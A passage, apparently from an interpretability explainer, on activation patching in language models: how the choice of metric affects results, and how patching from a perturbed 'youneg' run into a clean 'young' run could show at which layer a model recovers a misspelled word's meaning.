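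The choice of measure matters too. As with ablation, changes are hard to see in probabilities near 1, and counting correct answers credits only patches that change whether the answer is correct. Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or the way of corrupting the input could change the conclusions.

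Most of these patching experiments also start from failures, so they are more useful for explaining why a model sometimes gets a perturbed query wrong than why it usually gets one right. To help explain the successes, an experimenter could patch in the opposite direction, taking the state at the end of "youneg" from successive layers of the perturbed run and inserting it at "young" in the clean run. If the state from layer 3 breaks the answer but the state from layer 12 doesn't, the model has recovered enough of the word's meaning at that position by layer 12.
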